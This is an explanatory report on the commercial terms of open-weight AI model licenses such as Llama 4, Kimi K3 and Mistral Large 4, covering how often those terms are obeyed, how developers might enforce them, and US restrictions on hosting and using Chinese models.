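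The most common open licenses, MIT and Apache 2.0, reserve no commercial rights for the developer. The MIT license requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and the license text. Apache 2.0 adds a few duties, such as marking changed files, and gives users rights under the contributors' patents. A hosting company with billions in revenue can sell access to a model under either license without paying the developer. Mistral released Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of its current flagship, under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft advertised the model's "worldwide availability without regional restrictions."

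### User thresholds

Meta introduced the best-known restriction with Llama 2 in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that any organization with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a license. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same threshold and also includes the users of a company's affiliates. Meta can grant or refuse the license "in its sole discretion." Until Meta grants it, the company has no rights under the agreement and may not run Llama even for its own staff.

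Only a handful of companies are that large, among them Google and Apple, which compete with Meta. The clause covers self-hosting, selling hosted access and embedding only for these companies. A specialist hosting company with 50,000 customers can sell access to Llama 4 without paying Meta.

Meta counts a company's users once per version, in the month before release, and the clause excludes only companies that are already above 700 million. A company with 300 million users in March 2025 can keep using Llama 4 even if it later passes that limit, but Meta would count again for a new version under the same terms.

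Tencent's (2025) license for its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 has a nearly identical clause with a lower threshold of 100 million monthly users. It therefore applies to many more companies, including those that run large national shopping and messaging apps.

### Displaying the model's name

The *Modified MIT License* (2025), which Moonshot AI wrote for Kimi K2, adds the company's first restriction to the standard MIT text in one sentence. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" on their user interface, but they pay no fee. Both thresholds apply to the product that uses the model, so a large company can test Kimi in a small product without naming it.

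The rule has the most effect when a company embeds the model in a product, because users otherwise cannot tell which model they are using. It also applies to a hosting company whose service is large enough, but not to individual downloads or internal use.

Meta's naming rule applies to developers of any size. Anyone who distributes Llama 4 or offers a product containing it must display "Built with Llama," though a line in the product's documentation is enough. If a developer uses Llama or its outputs to train another model and releases the result, that model's name must begin with "Llama." The Llama 2 license was stricter and prohibited using the model to improve other language models. Tencent's license for Hunyuan Image 3.0 still has such a prohibition.

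Tencent's approach to the use of its name is almost the opposite of Moonshot's. It encourages companies to mark their products "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan," but requires them to tell users who provides the service and that Tencent does not endorse it. Moonshot, which was little known abroad, had more to gain from publicity.

### Separate agreements for hosting companies

Kimi K3's license keeps the name rule, though Willison notes that Moonshot AI no longer calls it a modified MIT license. The license also adds a condition for companies with a "Model as a Service" business, which Moonshot defines as giving others access to a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data." If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially.

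The group's revenue from all sources counts. A host that takes in $1.7 million a month reaches $20.4 million in a year and falls under the clause. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. The $20 million threshold in the name rule is much harder to reach because it applies to a single product's revenue in one month.

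The clause also restricts uses other than hosting. Suppose a bank with $5 billion in revenue owns a small subsidiary that sells hosted access to other models. Taken literally, the license requires the bank to reach an agreement with Moonshot before building K3 into its customer app, even if the subsidiary never uses K3. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell hosted access to models, so the clause covers their consumer products as well as their clouds.

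Moonshot's definition of a host excludes products that embed the model in "specific features or harnesses." A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools. The maker of a programming assistant would therefore probably have to display the name but would not need an agreement. OpenRouter, which only relays requests, is not a host either.

Internal use is free for everyone, but use counts as internal only if neither the model nor its outputs become available to third parties. Without an agreement, a large cloud company could use K3 to summarize its own meetings, but probably not to write software that it then sells.

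The exemption for certified hosting partners gives companies that don't want to reveal their supplier a reason to choose a host that has a contract with Moonshot. A company with a very popular app can either run K3 itself and display the name, or buy access from a certified partner and leave the name out.

Mistral's license is stricter than Moonshot's for companies that host the model and more lenient for everyone else. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Mistral Large 4* that the license for this trillion-parameter model uses the same concept of Model as a Service but has no revenue threshold. A two-person company that sells $50,000 of hosted access a year needs a license from Mistral but would not need an agreement with Moonshot. Companies that build the model into a product do not have to display any name.

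Both licenses are vague about the boundary between an embedded feature and hosting. A translation button is clearly an embedded feature and an API is clearly hosting, but a general chat product that lets customers type almost anything falls between them. Mistral's license does not specify when such customers gain meaningful control over the inputs, and Cornelißen advises developers to ask Mistral before they build such a product.

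### Non-commercial terms

Some developers require permission for all commercial use. According to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* by Old Zhang's AI Learning, the license for MiniMax M2.7 prohibits commercial use without written permission. There is effectively no size threshold, so someone selling a $5 app needs permission just as Microsoft does. The license prohibits hosting the model or embedding it in a product for profit without permission. It may also prohibit a firm from self-hosting the model, depending on whether running it for the firm's own business counts as commercial use.

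TokenFeed describes a milder rule for a MiniMax model it identifies as M1. Individuals may use the model however they like, including selling products built on it, but any company or other legal entity must contact MiniMax first. MiniMax said it would not necessarily charge a fee and that its main concern was businesses reselling API access.

This rule separates users by legal form instead of size. A freelancer who earns $200,000 a year from the model can ignore it, while two founders with a registered company and no customers have to write to MiniMax. If resellers were the concern, a hosting clause like Moonshot's would have covered them without affecting the founders. Both accounts of MiniMax's terms are secondhand, so their details are less certain than those of the Llama and Kimi licenses.

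### Excluded territories

Territorial exclusions are the exception, because they restrict individuals too. Llama 4 can process images as well as text, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to such multimodal models from any individual "domiciled in" the European Union and any company with its principal place of business there. A student living in Lyon therefore has no license to run the model at home, although an American corporation with an office in Lyon is licensed to run it.

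Meta lets someone who lives in the EU and works directly for a company based elsewhere use the multimodal models for that job, but not for personal projects. EU residents may also use finished products that contain the models, so foreign companies can still sell to them. The exclusion does stop EU residents from downloading the models individually, hosting them for themselves or others, or embedding them in products.

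Tencent's exclusion is broader. The Hunyuan Image 3.0 license does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and what matters is where people use the model, not where they are based. The license also binds people who use the model through a hosting company. It prohibits using the model's outputs in the excluded places too, so an advertising agency in Tokyo would breach the license if it made a picture with the model and displayed it on a billboard in Paris.

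These exclusions earn the developers nothing, and neither license includes a reason for them. The most likely explanation is that Meta and Tencent wanted to avoid legal risk under European and Korean rules on AI and personal data.

According to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, Tencent put geographic limits on the April 2026 preview of its language model Hy3 but removed them when it released the full version under Apache 2.0. Tencent is now working with the South Korean company Cafe24 to offer Hy3 in South Korea, where it had refused to license its image generator a year earlier.

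### Four users under three licenses

The licenses for Llama 4, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 put their restrictions in different places. Four invented American users illustrate this:

- a hobbyist who runs models on rented machines for her own projects
- a startup with 200,000 monthly users and $3 million in annual revenue, which builds a model into software for editing contracts
- a hosting company with $50 million in annual revenue, which sells API access to many models
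- a messaging platform with 750 million monthly users, both now and in March 2025, and $500 million in monthly revenue, which adds a translation button to its app and runs the model itself

| User | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Free | Free | Free |
| Startup | Free, must display "Built with Llama" | Free | Free |
| Hosting company | Free, must display "Built with Llama" | Needs an agreement with Moonshot | Needs a license from Mistral |
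| Messaging platform | Needs a license from Meta | Free, must display "Kimi K3" in the app | Free |

The hosting company and the platform get almost opposite results because Meta's clause depends on a company's size, while Moonshot's and Mistral's clauses depend mainly on what the company sells.

Small changes in the facts would change what the licenses allow some of these users to do. If the hosting company's revenue were $15 million, it could use K3 freely but would still need Mistral's permission. The platform would not need a license from Meta if it had had 400 million users in March 2025, even if it had grown since. If it started selling API access to any language model, it would need agreements with both Moonshot and Mistral, even for its translation button. If the hobbyist moved to Lyon, she would lose her rights to Llama 4 but keep her rights to the other two models.

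### The business case for giving weights away

Giving away a model's weights advertises the model. Programmers try it, report its faults and recommend it to their employers. Most of these programmers would never have paid much, and a small AI company could not afford to negotiate with each of them.

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies that host the model collect much of the revenue. A hosting clause in the license lets the developer claim part of that revenue while keeping the publicity from the release.

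The clause works because few teams can run such large models themselves. The standard version of Mistral Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 processors, according to documentation that Cornelißen cites, so a condition on hosts covers most paying customers. The developer can truthfully advertise free weights and still expect payment for much of the model's commercial use.

Better hardware could weaken this arrangement. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on Apple's M5 Ultra desktop computers. If businesses can run strong models in their own offices, fewer will need a host, and neither Moonshot nor Mistral charges for internal use.

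Competition also limits what a developer can charge. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Mistral reports 19.7 percent for Large 4, 19.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 17.8 for GLM-5.3 and 17.3 for Kimi K3. A host that dislikes one developer's price can offer customers another model that is nearly as good. Within a day of Z.ai releasing GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, nine hosts were competing to sell it. Mistral can prevent that kind of price competition over Large 4, but not competition from other models. It roughly halved its API prices between the preview in early October and the release of the weights, from $4.18 to $2.10 per million output tokens.

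### What Moonshot has earned so far

Moonshot's revenue was growing quickly before it had a hosting clause. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) dates the $100 million mark to early March, about a month after K2.5 came out. By mid-June, annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million, even though competitors were serving K2.5 without owing Moonshot anything.

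That is good evidence that a company can publish its weights and still have a profitable API, or at least a fast-growing one. It does not show how much more Moonshot could have earned by charging hosts. Computing capacity also limited Moonshot's sales, and some business customers offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepaid guarantees to get priority on its servers. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less when other hosts serve them, and it gains if those hosts pay it a share of their revenue.

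These revenue figures predate K3, so they don't measure what the hosting clause brings in. The best indication is Moonshot's asking price: Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, reports that it wanted as much as 30 percent of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. At that rate, a cloud company that sold $100 million of access to K3 would pay Moonshot $30 million, which it could keep under an MIT license, and would have to cover its server costs and profit from the remaining $70 million.

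The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not reached an agreement. Outlook Business lists the revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token use as open questions. Auditing matters because the hosts keep the records that determine Moonshot's share. Moonshot has discussed similar terms with other large customers, so 30 percent may be its usual opening offer.

A trade blacklisting of Moonshot could prevent large American hosts from signing the agreement that K3's license requires, and they would then have to stop selling the model or breach the license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put Moonshot on a blacklist. US officials accuse the company of using Anthropic's technology to build K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally, which Moonshot denies.

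### Have Chinese developers begun to charge?

Old Zhang's AI Learning argues that the era of free commercial use is ending in China. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM built their reputations over two years with MIT and Apache 2.0 releases. The article contrasts those releases with MiniMax's ban on commercial use, Kimi K2.5's name rule and Alibaba's decision to offer Qwen 3.6-Plus only through an API. K3's hosting clause, which came later, fits the argument better than any of these restrictions.

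Moonshot's name rule, though, dates from the first K2 release in July 2025, so it was not new in 2026, and it requires no payment. Other Chinese developers have kept or adopted permissive terms, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June and Tencent did with the full version of Hy3.

The change extends beyond China. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 but included a hosting clause in the license for Large 4. Meta's licenses have restricted its largest competitors since 2023. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes Meta's October release as a conditional return to open weights.

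How a developer makes its money explains part of the difference. Moonshot and Mistral depend heavily on selling access to their models, so every host is a competitor. Tencent has games, advertising and a cloud business, and it can profit from a popular model without charging for it. Z.ai doesn't fit this explanation, because it also sells access but lets competitors host GLM-5.2 for free. It may value market share over revenue for now, and as long as it does, hosts have an alternative to paying Moonshot.

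## Whether developer licenses are obeyed and can be enforced

To enforce a license, a developer has to discover that someone is using the model, prove which model it is, find a valid legal claim, and obtain a remedy worth the trouble. Each step is hard, and it is doubtful that American law gives developers any rights in weights. Public code that uses models with restrictive licenses mostly drops the restrictive terms. Large companies have more reason to be careful, but little of that reason comes from the threat of a lawsuit over the weights.

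### How often the terms disappear

The best evidence on compliance comes from GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They analyzed the structure of the code to exclude programs that only mentioned a model in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories, or project folders, that used 6,999 models. They then compared each model's license label with the license files in the repositories that used it.

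Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, 35.5 percent were counted as license violations. In most of these, the model had an AI-specific license, such as Llama's, and the repository had a permissive one, such as MIT. Only 0.4 percent of repositories kept the terms of the AI-specific licenses on the models they used.

The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on one rule. AI-specific licenses commonly require applications to pass on the original terms, so the researchers treated a permissive label on the application as a conflict. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were written for ordinary software, only 3.2 percent of the links counted as violations, and under an earlier study's rules, 1.1 percent did.

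A repository's license normally covers the programmer's own code. A short program that fetches Llama from Hugging Face when it runs contains no weights, so its author can license it under MIT without granting any rights to Llama. Anyone who runs the program still has to follow Meta's terms. The true rate of violation is therefore probably well below 35.5 percent, but users get no warning that other terms apply.

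*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model to an application. AI-specific terms disappeared in 44.2 percent of cases between dataset and model, and in 95.8 percent between model and application. For example, of the 321 applications that used the programming model StarCoder and declared a license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's AI-specific label.

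The table combines results from the two studies. Copyleft and share-alike licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same kind of terms.

| Original license | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% | Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% | Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 |
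| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% | Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 |
| AI-specific | 55.8% | 4.2% | Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 |
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% | Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 |

Both studies track license labels, which developers sometimes get wrong, and neither covers private software, where much of a model's commercial use takes place. The chains in the 2026 study also include only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face. Labels do not show whether a company has 700 million users or sells hosted access, so these studies do not test the clauses that matter most commercially.

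In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also traced models back to the ones they were built on, and found at least one license conflict in 52 percent of supply chains. They defined conflicts broadly, counting even an MIT-licensed program that uses an Apache 2.0 model. They reported 60 conflicts to the projects' developers, who confirmed 11 and had fixed eight. The other developers may have disagreed or not answered.

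People often fail to meet even the simple notice requirements of MIT and Apache 2.0. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that only 4.2 percent included the full license text. Most publishers had only named the license on the model's page. Among applications using models that did include the full text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 percent repeated the notice. Some of those applications may not redistribute the model, so they may not be required to repeat it.

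### How Moonshot identified Kimi inside Cursor

A developer is more likely to detect its model in a product than in a company's internal systems, because customers can examine how the product behaves. The best-documented case is Cursor's Composer 2, which launched in March 2026 to more than a million daily users. After some users found references to Moonshot's Kimi model, Moonshot staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, the team, led by Du Yulun, found the tokenizer identical to Kimi's and concluded that Composer 2 was a further-trained version of Kimi. The team publicly questioned Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell about license compliance and payment.

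A matching tokenizer is good evidence that one model was built from another, but not proof, since a developer can copy a tokenizer and train new weights from scratch. Cursor confirmed the link in its case by admitting that it had started from Kimi K2.5.

*Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts Cursor's annual recurring revenue above $2 billion. That is about $167 million a month, more than eight times the $20 million monthly threshold in Moonshot's naming rule. Going by the license text alone, Cursor should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" prominently.

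Moonshot employees accused Cursor of violating the license in posts they later deleted. Moonshot's official statement called Cursor's arrangement through Fireworks AI an authorized partnership and did not mention the naming rule. Cursor also said that it complied through its agreements with partners. A developer can waive its own license conditions, so the partnership may have removed Cursor's duty to display the name. Moonshot may also have wanted to keep a well-known customer and avoid a public dispute.

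Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, argues that cloud intermediaries make a model's license obligations invisible in practice, though the obligations still apply in theory. This fairly describes the Cursor case, in which outsiders could read Moonshot's public license but not the agreements that supposedly satisfied it. Kimi K3's exemption for customers of certified hosts has since formalized this kind of arrangement.

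### Proving a match in court

A court can require better evidence than a tokenizer test. In a Chinese case, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, sued the company Yiruike over a model that turns users' photos and videos into cartoon characters. Douyin had trained its model on artists' drawings and corresponding real-life images, and Yiruike's app B612 later offered a similar effect.

National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court compared the two models and found that their architecture and the data in their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image, were highly identical. Yiruike submitted no evidence of a substantial difference, and it lost the case.

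This method also works on many derivative models. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so comparing the files would still show which model was the original. Heavy retraining makes the comparison harder, and it fails for distilled models because they have their own weights. The developer also needs access to the suspect's file, which usually requires a court order.

### Does copyright cover weights?

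Copyright is the most useful claim for a developer because it can apply to anyone who copies a protected work without permission, even if they never agreed to a license. Courts have used copyright to enforce open-source software licenses, for example in the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. In 2024 a French appeals court awarded substantial damages against the telecommunications company Orange for violating such a license. But those cases involved software written by people, whereas model weights are produced by training.

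Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that model weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States. Copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the data and training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely functional.

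Copyright protects object code, which people cannot read either. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code because object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. Their argument is persuasive, but a court could still decide that directing the training process is enough to make someone an author.

Developers might claim copyright in something related to the weights instead, but these claims have problems too:

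- **The selection of training data.** American law protects a creative selection of material, but developers collect most of their data automatically. Even if the selection qualified, the model would rarely resemble it closely enough to count as a derivative work.
- **Works stored in the weights.** A developer could train a model to memorize text that the developer owns, then claim copyright in that text. But arguing that weights contain copies of their training material would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies.
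- **The software that runs the model.** Copyright probably covers this, but users can run the same weights with other software.

In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) noted that there was still no settled precedent on whether developer licenses can be enforced. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* says that many organizations take a calculated risk and act as though weights are copyrightable.

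In July 2026, in *GEMA v. Suno*, a regional court in Munich considered whether a model's weights infringed copyright in other people's work. The ruling is not final. A finding that weights can infringe someone else's copyright would not give the developer its own copyright in them.

### Claims under Chinese and European law

The Beijing court rejected Douyin's copyright claim but ruled in the company's favor on March 31, 2025, under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Douyin had invested heavily in its model and gained a commercial advantage from it. The court held that Yiruike's unauthorized use of the model's architecture and parameters violated recognized business ethics and harmed competition. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes the case as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way.

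Unfair competition law could help Chinese developers against a competitor that never accepted their license. It would be less useful against a hobbyist, and how it applies to open weights is uncertain. Yiruike had no permission, whereas a developer such as Moonshot gives everyone permission subject to conditions. Moonshot would have to persuade a court that breaking one of those conditions is also unfair competition.

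The European Union has a separate right for databases, which protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting their contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that this right could cover a weights file and make open-source license conditions easier to enforce. The protection would last 15 years and could extend to derivative models that reuse a substantial part of the original.

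This theory has a serious weakness, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that the investment must go into collecting existing material rather than creating new material, and training seems to create the weights. The article argues that training organizes information already in the data. If a court agreed, only makers based in the EU would benefit. The French company Mistral could use the right against a host that sold Large 4 without permission, but Moonshot could not use it to protect Kimi.

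### Contracts and copies from mirrors

A developer without copyright in its model weights can still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only the people who accepted it. Meta requires users to click to accept the Llama license on its official download pages. Suppose one user accepts it, then posts a copy on another site without the terms, and a hosting company downloads that copy and makes money from it. Meta may have a contract claim against the first user, who could be anonymous and have no money, but it has no contract with the host.

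Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the license terms changed or missing, and that a third-party interface let people use the image generator Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms.

Federal copyright law may override even a valid contract if the rights it creates under state law are equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a software license partly because contract rights, unlike copyright, depend on agreement. Many courts still follow that decision, but others, particularly in the Second and Sixth Circuits, have become more willing to reject contract claims that would create something like copyright where none exists.

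A ban on copying weights is vulnerable to this objection. A signed agreement in which a cloud company promises Moonshot a share of its revenue looks safer, because both companies negotiated it and it concerns payment. Henderson and Lemley think terms that restrict competition are the weakest, which casts doubt on clauses like Llama 2's ban on using the model to improve other language models.

### What a developer can obtain

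By late 2024, according to Henderson and Lemley, AI developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but no developer had sued for damages or an injunction. Letters and complaints to websites cost less than lawsuits and can work even when the legal claim is doubtful.

In March 2023, GitHub acted on a single copyright complaint from Meta (2023) against a network of 403 repositories, because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed as the original did. The action covered only copies on GitHub.

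Meta used a similar approach in May 2026 against Heretic, a free software project that publishes modified models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* says the project removed all its Llama derivatives after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf. The project also copied its code to a site hosted in Germany and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single provider. Heretic complied with this notice, but these steps may make future notices less effective.

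Meta's license also lets the company end a user's rights after any breach. ConductAtlas explains that the user must then delete the weights and any derivatives, and that the license does not specify whether the user gets time to fix the breach first. This is a real threat to an American company whose product runs on Llama.

Developer licenses are much harder to enforce against a foreign army. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and it said this use was unauthorized. The researchers had described their work in a paper, so the use could be detected and proved. Meta could end their license and demand deletion, but it had no practical way to make the army comply or to check whether it had.

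Territorial exclusions are also hard to enforce against individuals. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, complained that Llama 4's license excludes Europeans. Neither that complaint nor Hugging Face's public download counts, which are not broken down by country, show whether any Europeans stopped downloading the model. The exclusion is more likely to affect a European company that has to tell customers which models it uses.

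### Why large companies have more reason to comply

Large companies are sometimes careless with licenses. In their study of missing license texts, Jewitt and colleagues examined 462 permissively labeled models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face. Only seven of the 462 came with both the license text and a copyright notice. Intel, Microsoft and the research institute Ai2 were the only organizations to include the license text with any of their models or datasets.

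Those omissions carried little risk for the companies, since they were giving their own work away. Using another developer's model in a product is riskier. Business customers often require a supplier to promise that it has the rights to everything it sells, and to cover their losses if it does not. A company that has ignored a model's license cannot safely make that promise, even if the developer would probably lose in court.

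Acquisitions create similar pressure. A buyer's lawyers usually ask what outside software a company depends on and under what terms, a review that hobbyists don't face. A startup that ignored a naming rule for two years may have to disclose this, replace the model or accept a lower price.

The sums involved in copyright disputes also encourage caution. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, which a court approved in July 2026, cost the company $1.5 billion. The case concerned training data, not a license for weights, but it gives corporate lawyers a reason to ask where a model came from.

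License reviews can still miss problems. Jewitt and colleagues point out that the tools companies use to check software licenses cannot follow a model from its training data to an application. According to tianpan.co (2026), engineering teams should not check a license only when they download the model, because a growing product can later cross a user threshold.

Reputation matters too. Cursor had to explain itself within days because its many users wanted to know what was in the product. Congressional investigators later asked about the model too. A small company could probably have used Kimi the same way without anyone noticing. A large company may also want early access to the developer's next model, or enough server capacity to run the current one, and a license dispute would put both at risk.

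A cautious company can avoid all this by choosing a model with a familiar license. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* notes that corporate legal teams know how to evaluate MIT and Apache 2.0 for software, although these licenses fit models less well. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a license framework for AI models. If a bank's lawyers reject Kimi K3 because of its hosting clause and approve GLM-5.2 because it uses the MIT license, the clause has reduced K3's commercial reach even if Moonshot never enforces it.

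## Restrictions on hosting companies and business users in the importing country

To enforce its license, a developer has to detect a breach and then find a legal claim, but the government of an importing country can regulate companies on its territory whether or not anyone owns rights in the weights. It can decide which models hosting companies may sell and which models its own agencies and contractors use. How much these rules limit a model's use depends largely on how many of its users need a hosting company.

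### Who needs a hosting company

A computer runs a model at a useful speed only if its fast memory can hold all the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The published files are slightly larger, probably because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter. K3 uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, but it may use different ones for the next, so all of them have to be in memory.

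The computer also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. A good laptop has perhaps 32 or 64 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 30 billion parameters takes about 15 gigabytes at the same precision, so it fits with memory left over.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Smallest practical machine |
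|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small open model | 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | A good laptop |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 gigabytes | A top-end desktop computer |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | A group of data-center processors |

If Congress forbade American companies to sell hosted access to Kimi K3, nearly all individuals and most small companies would be unable to use it, even though downloading it remained legal. The same rule would hardly affect the 30-billion-parameter model. A hosting ban therefore suits a government worried about the most capable models, which are usually the largest, but does little for one worried about Chinese models in general, because a small model is often good enough for sorting emails or summarizing support calls.

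Large companies could also get around a rule on hosts by renting a cluster from a cloud company and installing K3 themselves. This would remain possible if the rule defined hosting as only selling access to a model. If the definition also covered renting out the machines, cloud companies would have to inspect what their customers run, which many customers would not accept.

Khawam considers chokepoints essential for export controls. In an importing country, hosting companies come closest to being chokepoints, but only for the largest models.

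### What the United States has adopted and what it is considering

As of early December 2026, every American restriction in force on using Chinese models applied to the government's own systems or purchases. Broader measures were under discussion, but none appears to have become a rule.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | The Defense Department | Law since December 2025 |
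| State bans on DeepSeek | State agencies and employees, on official devices | In force in several states |
| Advisory from three federal security agencies | Nobody | Issued September 8, 2026 |
| Entity List | Anyone who sends American goods or technology to a listed company | Covers Zhipu, reportedly under consideration for Moonshot |
| Sanctions | Americans who deal with a blacklisted company | Under consideration |
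| Liability for hosts | American companies that host Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration |
| Mandatory disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | Under consideration |

### Bans on the government's own use

The annual defense act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Texas had already banned the DeepSeek app from government-issued devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The Texas ban does not stop state employees from downloading DeepSeek's weights at home and running them.

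These bans are legally simple because a government needs no special power to decide what its own staff use. They are also fairly easy to enforce against an app, which an IT department can identify by name and block. Weights are harder to find. If an agency buys software that contains a renamed derivative of a DeepSeek model, its IT staff will probably learn of this only if the seller tells them.

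Procurement rules can have a much larger effect when they cover contractors. A 2018 defense law set a precedent by barring federal agencies from signing contracts with companies that use Huawei or ZTE equipment as an important part of any system, even one unrelated to the contract. A similar law on AI models would force a software company that earns 2 percent of its revenue from federal agencies to choose between that revenue and using Qwen, a Chinese model, anywhere in its business. Many companies would drop Qwen. A narrower rule, limited to work done under the contract, would let the company keep Qwen for its other customers, although some companies would drop it anyway to avoid running two sets of tools.

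The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued the September advisory. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees cited it for the agencies' assessment that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory does not oblige any company to stop using the Chinese developers' models, but it may influence companies whose security staff follow the agencies' advice. It also gives officials evidence to cite if they later decide to punish the developers.

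### What the Entity List forbids

Once the Commerce Department adds a foreign company to the Entity List, anyone who wants to send it an item subject to the export regulations needs a license, which the department usually refuses. The rule covers chips, software and unpublished technical information, including items that would otherwise need no license.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to listed companies, so it does not restrict someone in the United States from downloading weights published in China. Listing a developer therefore has little effect on the distribution of its models. The department listed Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in January 2025, but hosting companies were selling access to its GLM-5.2 within a day of the model's release in June 2026.

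A listing does affect how Americans work with the developer. Suppose an engineer at an American hosting company finds a way to make GLM run faster. She can post the code publicly, and Zhipu can download it, because published software is outside the export regulations. If she emails unpublished code to Zhipu's engineers, her company probably needs a license. The company may pay Zhipu for services, since money is not a controlled item, but it has to make sure that nothing controlled goes to Zhipu.

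Listing Moonshot would therefore make the hosting agreement that Kimi K3's license requires riskier for American cloud companies, but would not prohibit it. They could pay Moonshot a share of their revenue but would have to be careful about joint engineering. The larger effect would be on Moonshot's supply of American chips and software, and so on its future models, though the size of that effect is uncertain. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China, notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Zhipu built that model after more than a year and a half on the list. It might have built a better one sooner without the listing, but the listing did not keep it out of the top group.

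In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration "seems certain" to list more Chinese developers. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had not done so in response to the distillation allegations. Zhou instead describes a response of procurement bans, support for American open models, and technical defenses against distillation. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing their conversation history in ways that could expose a model's reasoning.

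### Sanctions and informational materials

Sanctions would restrict far more than a listing. If the Treasury Department put Moonshot on its main blacklist, Americans would generally have to stop paying the company, signing contracts with it and using its services. Microsoft could not agree to share K3 revenue with Moonshot, and an American programmer could not buy access to Moonshot's API. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table."

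It is much less clear that sanctions could stop the programmer from downloading K3 or a host from running it. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In 1988 Congress amended the act so that the president could not use it to restrict trade in informational materials. In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to materials in any format or medium of transmission. The exemption covers imports as well as exports, and commercial transactions as well as gifts.

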